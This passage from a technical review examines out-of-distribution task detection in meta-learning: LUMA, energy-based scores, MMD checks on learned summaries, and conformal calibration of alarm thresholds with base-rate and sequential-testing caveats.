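LUMA, which Park and colleagues presented at the AISTATS machine-learning conference in 2026, extends ALPaCA's approach from the last layer to the whole network and uses the prior score as its detector. A small change v in a network's weights shifts its outputs at inputs X by about J(X)v, where J(X) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. LUMA treats this linear approximation as the model and gives v a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ. The quantities in the score are then

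m = J(X)μ and C = J(X) Σ J(X)ᵀ + σ²I,

where σ is the noise level. Meta-training lowers the score on the support sets of the training tasks by adjusting μ, Σ and the weights around which the approximation is taken.

A full covariance matrix Σ is impractical for large networks, because a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. LUMA restricts Σ to r directions in weight space and learns one variance for each. In the sine experiments, the network has 1,761 weights and r is 10. The directions are the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix, along which changing the weights most alters the predictions on the training tasks. Because these directions shift early in training, LUMA keeps Σ fixed to the identity matrix for the first half of training and then computes them. Random directions also worked on the small network, but on an image task they gave worse predictions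 than MAML.

One Gaussian is a poor description of a training set that mixes different kinds of task. When Park and colleagues fitted one to sines and lines together, its average function lay between the two families and matched neither. The full version of LUMA uses α Gaussians that share the same features, and averages their likelihoods:

score = −log [ (1/α) Σ_j exp(−score_j) ].

A task needs to fit only one of them to get a low score, and LUMA makes its predictions with the one that fits best. Training doesn't require family labels for the tasks, but the designer has to choose α.

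#### The detection tests

Park and colleagues used three families of curves on inputs from −5 to 5, with a little noise on the support labels:

- sines A sin(x + φ) + 1, with A from 0.1 to 5 and φ from 0 to π
- lines ax, with a from −1 to 1
- quadratics a(x − φ)² + 0.5, with a from −0.2 to 0.2 and φ from −2 to 2

The learners trained either on sines alone or on sines and lines, and every family left out of training counted as OOD. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD task scores higher than a random in-distribution task, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the two methods not yet described, TNP-D is a neural process built on a transformer, and deep kernel transfer (DKT) fits a Gaussian process, a Gaussian distribution over functions, to learned features.

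| Method | Sines, 5 points | Sines, 10 points | Sines and lines, 5 points | Sines and lines, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| TNP-D | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.534 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.820 | 0.944 | 0.668 | 0.836 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.579 |
| DKT | 0.253 | 0.471 | 0.195 | 0.423 |

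The conditional neural process detected OOD tasks almost perfectly when trained on one family, but no better than chance when trained on two. Park and colleagues attribute this to its single-vector summary of the support set, in which a foreign task is hard to separate from a familiar task of another family. That may be right, but other results suggest that in-context learners can handle several families. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on a mixture of three kinds of regression task, and its predictions stayed close to those of the exact Bayesian mixture. The problem could therefore be the score. Park and colleagues define it precisely for LUMA but do not state what they computed for the neural processes or for DKT. The two tests also use different OOD sets, with lines and quadratics in the first but only quadratics in the second.

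An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector ranks tasks in the wrong order more often than not. At DKT's 0.253, a foreign curve looked more familiar than a sine about three times out of four. Park and colleagues explain that DKT's uncertainty concerns single inputs, not whole tasks. That would account for a score near chance, but not for a reversed one. The reversal may have occurred because lines and shallow quadratics are smoother than most of the sines, and so easier for a generic Gaussian process to explain. Any likelihood score can have this problem, because a simple dataset near the prior's mean gets a high likelihood wherever it came from. Flipping the sign would have turned 0.253 into 0.747, but a designer would need examples of OOD tasks to know to flip it.

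LUMA's own results are strong, but the tests were easy. The noise was small, and LUMA was given the exact noise level. The function families also sit at different heights, with sines centered on 1, lines passing through 0 and quadratics turning at 0.5. The paper includes a harder problem, predicting the orientation of objects in photographs, but reports only prediction errors for it.

The OOD tasks did not include sines with parameters outside the training ranges, which a detector with a Gaussian prior can miss. Every training sine can be written as 1 + u sin x + v cos x, where v has a mean of 1.62 and a standard deviation of 1.27 over the training ranges. (LUMA's learned average curve was a cosine of amplitude 1.5, so it had found roughly this prior.) The curve 1 + 5 cos x is a possible training task, but it lies 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. The curve 1 − cos x lies only 2.1 standard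 deviations away, even though it needs a phase of 3π/2, which never occurs in training. An ideal Gaussian detector would therefore rate 1 − cos x as more familiar than 1 + 5 cos x. The near-perfect scores in the table show that LUMA can recognize functions of the wrong shape, but they don't test whether it can recognize sines with the wrong parameters.

The closed form also limits LUMA to regression with Gaussian noise in the labels. For classification, the energy-based scores of Chen and colleagues serve a related purpose.

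### Adding up one-step-ahead losses

Many meta-learners, including PFNs and other in-context learners, have no explicit prior from which to compute m and C. They can still produce the score, because a joint probability is a product of conditional ones:

−log p(y₁, …, y_K | x₁, …, x_K) = Σ_k −log p(y_k | x_k, examples 1 to k − 1).

A task's score is the sum of the learner's losses as it predicts each label from the examples before it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 1984 proposed judging a forecaster by this sum. The sum is also the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and the same learner, so a task counts as unfamiliar when the learner compresses its labels poorly.

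In the Gaussian case, *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems* (2026) writes each term as ½(log 2π + log S + e²/S), where e is the prediction error and S the predicted variance. In the linear example, scoring the examples one at a time gives the same total as before. With no examples, the learner predicts y = 1 at x = 1 with variance 0.02. The label is −1, so e²/S = 4/0.02 = 200. That label moves the estimated slope to 0, so the learner predicts 0 at x = 2, with variance 0.03. The label is −2, which adds 4/0.03 = 133, for a total of 333. Taking the examples in the opposite order gives 320 and 13, which also add up to 333.

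A transformer that predicts every label in a sequence from the ones before it returns all K terms in a single forward pass. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) defines the standard training loss for such networks as exactly this sum, averaged over training tasks, so the detector needs no new components. A PFN that takes a support set and a query needs K passes, each with one more example in the support set than the last. Some networks never train on an empty support set and can't be used to compute the first term. Omitting that term loses a lot when there are few examples, as in the linear example, where it contributed 200 of the 333.

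The separate terms, unlike their total, can show whether the learner is adapting to the task. Two more examples from the slope of −1, again at x = 1 and x = 2, would add only 9.5 and 20.8 to the squared distance, because the learner's predictions have moved toward that slope. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves more generally that the exact posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, if the prior gives that task any positive density. The losses therefore eventually settle. For a straight line under a prior of sine curves, they would stay high. Terms that fall quickly therefore suggest a task that is rare but learnable, while terms that stay high suggest one that the prior excludes.

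### When the network's probabilities are themselves in doubt

All this assumes that the network predicts as a Bayesian learner would. A well-trained network comes close to this on tasks from the prior, so its score is nearly exact on average. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discusses how reordering the examples can change a transformer's probabilities, and therefore individual scores, although the exact score doesn't depend on the order. Averaging the predicted probabilities over several orders helps, and the paper proves that this does not increase the expected loss.

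Training barely constrains the network on tasks outside the prior. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that even capable transformers depart from the Bayesian prediction on such tasks. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the architecture of a PFN cannot by itself guarantee Bayesian behavior under arbitrary shifts. The detector therefore relies on the network's probabilities for tasks where nobody has checked them.

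The departures are sometimes improvements. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training directions all lie within some angle of a fixed axis. Transformers reached a general solution once that angle was about 120°, or about 135° with noisy labels. These networks output point predictions, but the result also bears on a summed loss. On a direction that the prior excludes, the exact score would keep rising with every example, while the error of a transformer trained on a wide enough range of directions would stay low.

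Zhu and colleagues observed something similar in a network that receives its prior as data. They place 20 other datasets before the support set, all from tasks that share a prior with the new one. Changing those datasets changes the prior without retraining, so a designer could use the same mechanism to update what counts as familiar. In training, the average regression weight of the tasks ranged from −8 to 8. Within that range, the network matched a Bayesian method that inferred the prior from the same datasets. When the average fell outside the range and the new task had few examples, the network's predictions were closer than the Bayesian method's to those of a reference that knew the true prior. The researchers conjecture that the network extrapolates from the priors in its training data.

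When a network handles a foreign task well, the shift is benign, so a low score correctly indicates that no fallback is needed, but it fails to identify the task as foreign. The network's score reflects both whether a task needs a fallback and whether it is foreign, while exact inference, where computationally feasible, measures only whether it is foreign.

The early terms are the most reliable. The network predicts the first label from x₁ alone, so if x₁ is ordinary, training has covered that prediction thoroughly, and the foreign label is used only to score it. From the second term on, the foreign label is part of the network's input, and every later probability is an extrapolation. A cautious designer could put each example first in turn and use only the loss on that first label, but this would ignore how the labels fit together. In the linear example, such a detector would catch the slope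 of −1 but accept the labels 1.2 and 1.8.

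## Scoring a task by its inputs and its learned representation

A likelihood of labels given inputs barely responds to unusual inputs. In the linear example, the squared distance averages 2 for any pair of inputs if the slope comes from the prior, so only the determinant depends on where the inputs lie. Moving them from 1 and 2 to 10 and 20 raises the average score by 2.2, but moving them close to zero lowers it by 0.9, whichever inputs were common in meta-training. A support set with inputs that the learner has never seen can therefore look more familiar than an ordinary one. A detector can avoid this by scoring the joint probability of the inputs X and the labels Y:

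−log p(X, Y) = −log p(X) − log p(Y | X).

Chen and colleagues built Energy-Based Meta-Learning (EBML) around this joint probability. They also object that earlier Bayesian meta-learners describe the task distribution with simple forms such as Gaussians, which may fit it poorly. For example, a Gaussian prior over sine curves made an impossible curve look more familiar than a possible one.

### Two energy functions

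An energy function E is a neural network that outputs one number for each possible u. It defines the distribution p(u) = exp(−E(u))/Z, so lower energy means higher probability. The distribution can take almost any shape, including several separate clusters. The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It is usually impossible to compute, but a detector does not need it if it only ranks cases under one distribution.

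EBML adds two energy functions to a meta-learner that compresses the support set into a latent code φ. In a conditional neural process, φ is the single vector that summarizes the examples. In a classifier that compares queries with class averages, φ is the set of averages. The data energy describes single examples from a task with code φ, and the prior energy describes which codes are common:

p(x, y | φ) = exp(−E_data(x, y, φ)) / Z_data(φ)

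p(φ) = exp(−E_prior(φ)) / Z_prior

The exact likelihood of a support set would average over all codes, which is too expensive. EBML instead uses a standard lower bound on the log-likelihood, evaluated at the one code that the meta-learner computes. The resulting score, the Energy Sum, takes a single forward pass:

score = Σ_j E_data(x_j, y_j, φ) + E_prior(φ).

The two terms detect different problems. In the linear example, the adapted slope corresponds to φ. After the learner adapts to twenty examples from a task with slope −1, its fit no longer reveals a problem, but the adapted slope is almost 20 prior standard deviations from the mean, so the prior energy would be high. The data energy is high when the examples are still hard to explain after adaptation, or when their inputs are unusual.

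The Energy Sum leaves out both normalizing constants, so it is only approximately proportional to a task's negative log-likelihood, though Chen and colleagues describe it as proportional. Z_prior is the same for every task, but Z_data(φ) depends on the code. If Z_data(φ) varies a lot between tasks, the ranking by energy can differ from the ranking by likelihood.

Training cannot simply lower the energy of real examples, since a network could do that by giving everything low energy. It must also raise the energy of "negative" samples drawn from the model's own current distribution. To draw one, the algorithm starts from a random point u and repeats a noisy step downhill,

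u ← u − (η²/2) ∇E(u) + η × noise,

where η sets the step size and the amount of noise. The samples collect wherever the model currently assigns low energy. If no real data lie there, the update raises the energy and the model stops treating that region as familiar. When the samples resemble the real data, the two effects cancel. EBML does this both for examples, given a code, and for the codes themselves. It needs no OOD tasks for training. A separate output network, trained with the usual loss, makes the predictions, so adding a detector need not make the learner less accurate. On familiar sine curves, EBML's mean squared error was 0.009, the same as that of the conditional neural process it was built on.

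### Tests on sine curves, molecules and images

The sine test is harder than LUMA's because the OOD tasks are also sines. The training curves have amplitudes from 1 to 4, phase shifts from 0 to 0.5π and a frequency of 1. Each OOD curve has one parameter outside these values: an amplitude of 0.1–0.8 or 4.2–5, a phase shift of 0.6π–0.75π, or a frequency of 1.1–1.25. The training tasks have only two to five support points.

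The second test uses DrugOOD, a benchmark for drug discovery. Each task is to predict how strongly molecules bind to a target, given 10 to 50 labelled molecules of similar size. The OOD tasks involve molecules of other sizes, so the inputs change.

Chen and colleagues compared EBML with four Bayesian or probabilistic meta-learners, using two scores for each. One is the learner's predicted standard deviation, averaged over the support points, and the other is the average negative log-likelihood of the support labels. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD tasks.

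| Score | Learner | Sines | DrugOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation | ABML | 0.501 (97.2%) | 0.578 (74.8%) |
| | F-PACOH-GP | 0.495 (94.2%) | 0.817 (32.0%) |
| | Conditional neural process | 0.227 (99.6%) | 0.936 (13.0%) |
| | MetaFun | 0.766 (82.4%) | 0.857 (58.2%) |
| Label likelihood | ABML | 0.825 (61.0%) | 0.810 (47.6%) |
| | F-PACOH-GP | 0.918 (52.4%) | 0.377 (85.2%) |
| | Conditional neural process | 0.956 (34.2%) | 0.173 (91.4%) |
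| | MetaFun | 0.963 (32.0%) | 0.835 (65.2%) |
| Data energy only | EBML | 0.965 (29.4%) | 0.997 (2.2%) |
| Energy Sum | EBML | 0.977 (14.2%) | 0.998 (1.4%) |

The baselines perform inconsistently across datasets. With the conditional neural process, the label likelihood works well on sines but ranks the drug tasks almost exactly backwards, while the predicted standard deviation does the opposite. A designer who chose between the two scores using one dataset would therefore choose the wrong one for the other.

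Unlike LUMA's score, the likelihood baselines measure the learner's fit after adaptation, so the comparison doesn't show how a likelihood computed under the prior would have performed.

Flagging OOD drug tasks is useful because the learners predict poorly on them. The squared correlation between predicted and true binding strengths averaged 0.45 to 0.54 on familiar tasks, depending on the learner, and 0.05 to 0.07 on OOD tasks. But detection may have been easy, because molecular size defines the domains. A detector that only counted atoms might also separate them, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

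The image tests used Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets, and each task had five classes with one labelled image per class. The training tasks came from seven of the datasets, including aircraft, birds and fungi, and the OOD tasks came from five others, including traffic signs and handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues added EBML to two classifiers. Simple-CNAPs adapts to a support set in one forward pass, and TSA adds small modules to a pretrained network and fits them by gradient descent. The Energy Sum reached an AUROC of 0.970 with Simple-CNAPs and 0.991 with TSA. At the threshold that caught 95% of the OOD tasks, it also wrongly flagged 6.7% of the familiar tasks with Simple-CNAPs and 3.6% with TSA.

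The best baseline for Simple-CNAPs was ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.905 and a false-alarm rate of 43.6%. The best for TSA was the Mahalanobis distance between image features, with an AUROC of 0.945 and a false-alarm rate of 23.8%. That distance reached an AUROC of only 0.712 with Simple-CNAPs, and the largest raw class score was no better than chance with either network. Plain softmax confidence reached 0.855 with Simple-CNAPs and 0.893 with TSA. Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* that the softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. An image that fits every class badly lowers all the scores, which can leave the confidence unchanged.

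Two ablations explain EBML's advantage. On the sines, adding the prior energy to the data energy cut the false-alarm rate from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding a Gaussian prior on the codes of a conditional neural process only cut it from 38.4% to 34.4%, so the flexible shape of EBML's prior seems to matter. On the drug tasks, the data energy alone already separated nearly all the OOD tasks from the in-distribution ones. The other ablation used the same training procedure but modelled only the labels given the inputs. Chen and colleagues report that modelling inputs and labels jointly was significantly better at detecting OOD drug tasks. This is the most direct evidence that a detector should model the inputs too.

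### Pulling a flagged task towards familiar ones

EBML also offers a response to a flagged task. Fitting many weights to five labelled images invites overfitting, and the prior energy can limit it. The method introduces task-specific weights ζ, which affect the code φ, and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimize

Σ_j E_data(x_j, y_j, φ) + max(E_prior(φ) − m, 0),

where m is the average prior energy of the training tasks. The first term keeps the learner accurate on the support set. (In the image tests, the classifier's ordinary loss takes its place.) The second term pulls the code towards those of familiar tasks and stops once the code is as familiar as the training average.

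As the codes of OOD image tasks moved towards the familiar region, the class averages moved further apart and accuracy on the queries rose. Average accuracy on the five OOD datasets increased only slightly, from 59.2% with ordinary TSA to 60.2%. All five improved, by between 0.5 points on the image collection CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on traffic signs, but the reported margins of error overlap in every case. The same procedure raised accuracy on the seven familiar datasets from 76.4% to 76.8%, so some of the benefit has little to do with tasks being OOD.

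This response relies more heavily on the learned prior when the detector has found the task unlike those that shaped that prior. This makes sense if the support set is too small to learn from alone and the task still shares something with the training tasks. Otherwise it can do harm. In the linear example, pulling an adapted slope of −0.96 back towards 1 would make the predictions worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some OOD tasks might do better if the learner adapted from scratch, without the pull, and they leave choosing between the two for each task to future work. A system that uses this method also has to keep the original score, because the adjustment is designed to make the code look familiar.

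The detector doesn't make that choice, because the learner can still handle an unfamiliar task well. Before any pull, TSA classified 74.7% of queries correctly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that counts as OOD here, compared with 51.9% on textures, one of its training datasets.

### Giving the summaries a known distribution

Amortized posterior estimators also compress their data. A summary network h turns a dataset x into a fixed number S of summary statistics, z = h(x), and an inference network turns z into a distribution over the simulator's parameters. A detector could look for unusual values of z, but ordinary training doesn't constrain their distribution. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt and colleagues therefore train the summary network so that the summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard Gaussian, and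 they treat a real dataset as suspect if its summaries don't fit that distribution.

They measure the fit with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions P and Q through samples from each:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. The kernel k is a measure of similarity that is largest for identical points and falls towards zero with distance. If P and Q are the same, points are as similar across the two samples as within them, and MMD² is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, it is zero only in that case. The training loss becomes

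−log q(θ | h(x)) + γ MMD²[ summaries of simulated data, standard Gaussian ],

where q is the estimated posterior, θ the true parameters of the simulation and γ the weight of the new term. The first part trains the estimator as usual and the second shapes the summaries. Nothing in the loss requires real or OOD data.

After training, the detector computes the MMD between the summaries of new datasets and those of fresh simulations. A small calculation shows how this behaves with one summary statistic and one new dataset. With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the comparison with a standard Gaussian gives

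MMD² = 1.58 − 1.41 exp(−z²/4).

The measure is 0.16 at z = 0, 1.43 at z = 3 and 1.58 at z = 6. It isn't zero even for a perfectly typical dataset, because one point can't match a whole distribution, so the user has to compare the result with values from simulated datasets. It hardly changes beyond z = 3, so a single narrow kernel gives little information about how extreme a dataset is. Schmitt and colleagues add together kernels of several widths, which makes the measure sensitive over a longer range. A different family of kernels gave them essentially the same results.

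### Shifts that the summaries hide

The simplest experiment estimates the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 observations. The simulator draws each mean from a standard Gaussian and gives each observation a variance of 1. With S = 2, the minimum number of summaries needed for two means, the MMD rose when the true means came from a different distribution. It did not rise when the observations had the wrong variance or when some came from another noise distribution. With S = 4, it rose in all three cases.

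The wrong variance goes undetected because the two ideal summaries amount to the averages of the observations. Across datasets, each average has a variance of 1 + 1/100 = 1.01 under the simulator. If the observations really had a variance of 4, this would become 1 + 4/100 = 1.04, which is hard to distinguish from 1.01. The individual observations would show the difference clearly, but the summary network has discarded that information because it isn't needed to estimate the means under the assumed model.

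Some shifts can't be detected from summaries, however much data is available. Schmitt and colleagues give an example in which the simulator produces two observations with a common mean and a variance of 2 each, while the real variances are 1 and 3. If the summary is the average of the two observations, its variance is (2 + 2)/4 = 1 in the simulator and (1 + 3)/4 = 1 in reality. The averages follow the same distribution, so no test on them can distinguish the two processes. Keeping both observations as two summaries would reveal the difference. An unusual distribution of summaries implies an unusual distribution of data, but the reverse doesn't hold.

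A network can also lose the information needed to recognize foreign data even when its designers have not restricted the number of summaries. Willette and colleagues describe "feature collapse", in which a network maps OOD inputs to the same features as familiar ones. One remedy constrains every layer so that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances too much. Willette and colleagues combine features from such a network with covariances that a second network predicts from the support set, since five examples are too few to estimate a covariance directly. Their method lowers confidence on individual foreign queries, not on whole tasks, but a task detector that relies on collapsed features would also fail to tell foreign inputs from familiar ones. EBML has some protection because its data energy depends on the separate examples as well as the code, whereas the MMD test uses only the summaries.

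In a five-dimensional version of the Gaussian problem with 20 unknown parameters, 40 summaries were enough for the test to detect wrong priors, heavy-tailed observations and contaminated noise. The test also works with summaries designed by experts. In a model of tumor tissue, Schmitt and colleagues passed four such statistics, including the numbers of cancer and stromal cells, through a small network that made them Gaussian. When 75% of cells were subject to tissue death, which the simulator did not include, the MMD values did not overlap with those of ordinary simulations.

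These tests often pool many datasets from the same altered process, but a meta-learner may have to judge a single task. Schmitt and colleagues trained an estimator on a full COVID-19 epidemic simulator and tested it on time series from three reduced versions, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. With five series, the test detected all three versions almost every time. With one series, it detected the version without public-health interventions 99.8% of the time, the version without reporting effects 78.9% and the version without a "carrier" stage of infection 63.1%.

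The test did not flag Germany's reported cases from March and April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the simulator was well specified for that period. But this result is weak evidence that the simulator was right, because this was also a single series, and the test would fail to detect a missing carrier stage 37% of the time in that setting.

### How well the alarm tracks posterior error

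Schmitt and colleagues also propose the MMD as a proxy for posterior estimation errors, which users can't normally measure. They tested this with a model of how people make quick decisions, in which exact inference is possible but slow. They altered 10% of the reaction times in each dataset and compared the network's posteriors with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, again using MMD. The table gives medians, with 95% intervals for the posterior error.

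| Reaction times | Posterior error | MMD of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.25 (0.13–0.56) | 0.45 |
| Some very slow | 0.55 (0.23–1.01) | 1.18 |
| Some slow, some fast | 1.90 (0.83–3.18) | 2.33 |
| Some very fast | 2.66 (1.44–3.40) | 2.68 |

The two measures rank the four cases in the same order. They matched less closely in an experiment where the network had to infer the handwriting style of digits. It trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then received unusual styles of those digits as well as the unseen digits 5 to 9. Every shift raised both the MMD and the error, but a higher MMD did not reliably mean a higher error. Among the unseen digits, 9 had the highest MMD (5.70, against 3.49 to 4.03 for the others) and the lowest error (0.75, against 0.84 to 0.99). In a variant where the inference network also received the digit's label, the unusual styles had an MMD of only 0.17 and an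 error of 0.90, while the digit 9 had an MMD of 2.47 and an error of 0.69.

In the Gaussian experiment, the test with two summaries missed the wrong variance and noise, but those shifts hardly moved the estimated means away from the exact posterior means under the assumed model. With four summaries, the test caught both shifts, but the estimates were worse, probably because the extra summaries pass the unfamiliar variance to the inference network, which then has to extrapolate. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using more summaries when detecting a wrong simulator is the priority and fewer when robust estimates matter more.

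"Robust" has a narrow meaning here, since the comparison is with the posterior of the assumed model, which may be wrong. If the true variance is 4, the average of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true mean. The assumed model's posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its intervals are half as wide as they should be. An estimator with two summaries can match that posterior without error and trigger no alarm.

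*BayesFlow 2* describes checks of this kind as part of the normal workflow for amortized inference. The library compares the summaries of real data with those of simulations, using any outlier score the user chooses. The Gaussian training term is optional, and including it makes a simple score such as the Mahalanobis distance appropriate. The paper recommends at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters, or at least four to eight for the two Gaussian means. Using this many summaries favors detection over robustness. *BayesFlow 2* calls responding to an alarm an active field of research and notes that training on simulations with added outliers can make an estimator much more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean data.

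## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

To turn a task score into an alarm, a designer has to choose the score above which a task counts as OOD. Outside textbook cases like the linear example, theory rarely supplies this number, so the usual remedy is to measure what familiar tasks score:

1. Before meta-training, set aside K in-distribution tasks and use them for nothing else. (K counted support labels in earlier formulas, but here it counts these calibration tasks.)
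2. After meta-training, compute the task score of each one.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the share of in-distribution tasks that the detector may flag, and set the threshold near the (1 − α) quantile of the K scores.
4. Score each new task in the same way and flag it if its score exceeds the threshold.

### How held-out tasks limit false alarms

The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. It requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the K held-out tasks and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new task is in distribution and no scores tie, it is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. When the threshold is the m-th highest held-out score, the new task exceeds it exactly when it ranks among the top m, so

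P(false alarm) = m / (K + 1).

Nguyen and colleagues calibrate CALD, their monitor for PFNs, in this way, except that low values trigger the alarm. They set m to α(K + 1), rounded up. Rounding adds less than 1 to m, so the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 5% and K = 50, as in their experiments, this bound is about 7%, and the exact rate is 3/51, or 5.9%. Their appendix also derives a tighter bound of α, but the proof counts one rank too few. With m = 1, its count would imply that false alarms never happen, but a familiar task ranks first with probability 1/(K + 1).

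Rounding down keeps the rate below α, here at 2/51 or 3.9%, but misses more OOD tasks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express this version as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out tasks that score at least as high) / (K + 1).

The detector flags the task if p ≤ α. With K held-out tasks, p is never below 1/(K + 1), so a 5% test needs at least 19 held-out tasks and a 1% test needs at least 99.

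These rates are averages over all possible calibration sets. For a single set, Bates and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution, which is wide when K is small. With K = 50 and m = 3, about one calibration set in nine gives a true rate above 10%. More tasks help, but slowly when α is small. With 1,600 calibration points, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 12% when the nominal rate is 10%, but it can still exceed 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for most calibration sets. With 1,000 points and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

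If a program generates the tasks, as it does for sine curves and PFNs, held-out tasks take almost no effort to produce and K can be in the thousands. However, a threshold set on synthetic datasets limits false alarms only on datasets from the same generator. For the limit to hold in deployment, the held-out tasks must be exchangeable with the familiar tasks that appear there. A designer who expects new image classes in deployment should therefore calibrate on new classes, even though those tasks are OOD by Setlur and colleagues' definition.

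OOD tasks that slip into the calibration set make the test miss real outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that these tasks usually have high scores, which inflates the p-values. With K = 50 and m = 3, three such tasks are enough to put the threshold at an OOD score.

### Why training tasks make poor calibration tasks

Meta-training fits the learner to its training tasks, so these tasks tend to get lower anomaly scores than new tasks from the same distribution. A threshold set on the training scores is therefore too low and causes extra false alarms. Suppose a detector fits a Gaussian to the codes of 50 training tasks, where each code is a list of ten numbers, and scores a task by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Even if the codes are Gaussian, the training tasks score 9.8 on average, while new tasks from the same distribution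 score 13.2. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores would flag about a quarter of these new tasks instead of 5%.

This gap shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, but a flexible network can closely fit many more tasks than a Gaussian can. The shortcut appears in published systems. For example, Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* that the threshold of their OOD check "can be set using the pre-training tasks".

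The threshold also has to match the size of the support set. In the linear example, the 95% limit on the squared distance was 5.99 for two labels and 31.4 for twenty. The two-label limit would flag 99.9% of familiar tasks with twenty labels. The twenty-label limit would miss a two-label task with a slope five prior standard deviations from the mean (0.5), because its squared distance is only 20.8 without noise. Dividing the score by the number of labels doesn't solve the problem, because the limits still differ, at 3.0 and 1.6 per label. A designer can instead cut the held-out tasks down to the size of the new task's support set and compute the p-value from those, which makes p-values comparable across sizes.

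### When OOD tasks are rare

Even a well-calibrated detector can raise mostly false alarms when OOD tasks are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 tasks are OOD and that the detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD tasks and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution tasks, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would need a false-alarm rate just under 1%. For nine in ten to be correct, it would need a rate of about 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration tasks.

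Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be. In meta-learning, the acceptable rate depends on the fallback. If the fallback is almost as accurate as the learner on familiar tasks, 495 false alarms may be tolerable, but they would take a lot of work if a person had to review each one.

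When tasks arrive in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can control the share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values of the N tasks from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/N, and flags the first i tasks. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms is then at most q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration tasks. Rare OOD tasks need very small p-values to be flagged. For example, flagging about 100 of 10,000 tasks with q = 10% requires p-values of 0.001 or less, and so about 1,000 calibration tasks.

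Other standard procedures fail when p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's test, for example, combines the p-values in a batch to decide whether the batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5% for large batches three times the size of the calibration set. They provide a corrected version.

### Checking again as data arrive

The rank argument covers a single check, but a learner that receives its support examples one at a time might rescore the task after each one. Even if the threshold for each support-set size gives a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every check. Successive scores share most of their data, so this chance grows more slowly than it would for independent checks. Still, in a two-sided test of a Gaussian average at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks produce at least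 one false alarm about 19% of the time.

Repeatedly checking a standard confidence bound as data arrive raises the chance of an error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* by simulating random successes and failures. They computed a standard lower confidence bound on the success rate with a nominal error rate of 10%. When they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, the error rate was about right. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of sequences in which the bound exceeded the true success rate at least once quickly rose above 10%. Splitting the permitted error among the checks keeps the overall error rate within 10%, but the bounds are looser than those of a method designed for continuous monitoring.

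Such methods often work like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The capital is then a test martingale, a non-negative quantity whose expected next value under the hypothesis equals its current value. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses Ville's inequality, which states that under the hypothesis, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. If nothing is wrong, a system that raises an alarm at a capital of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one, however often it checks. An e-value is the payoff of one such bet, a non-negative number with an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis.

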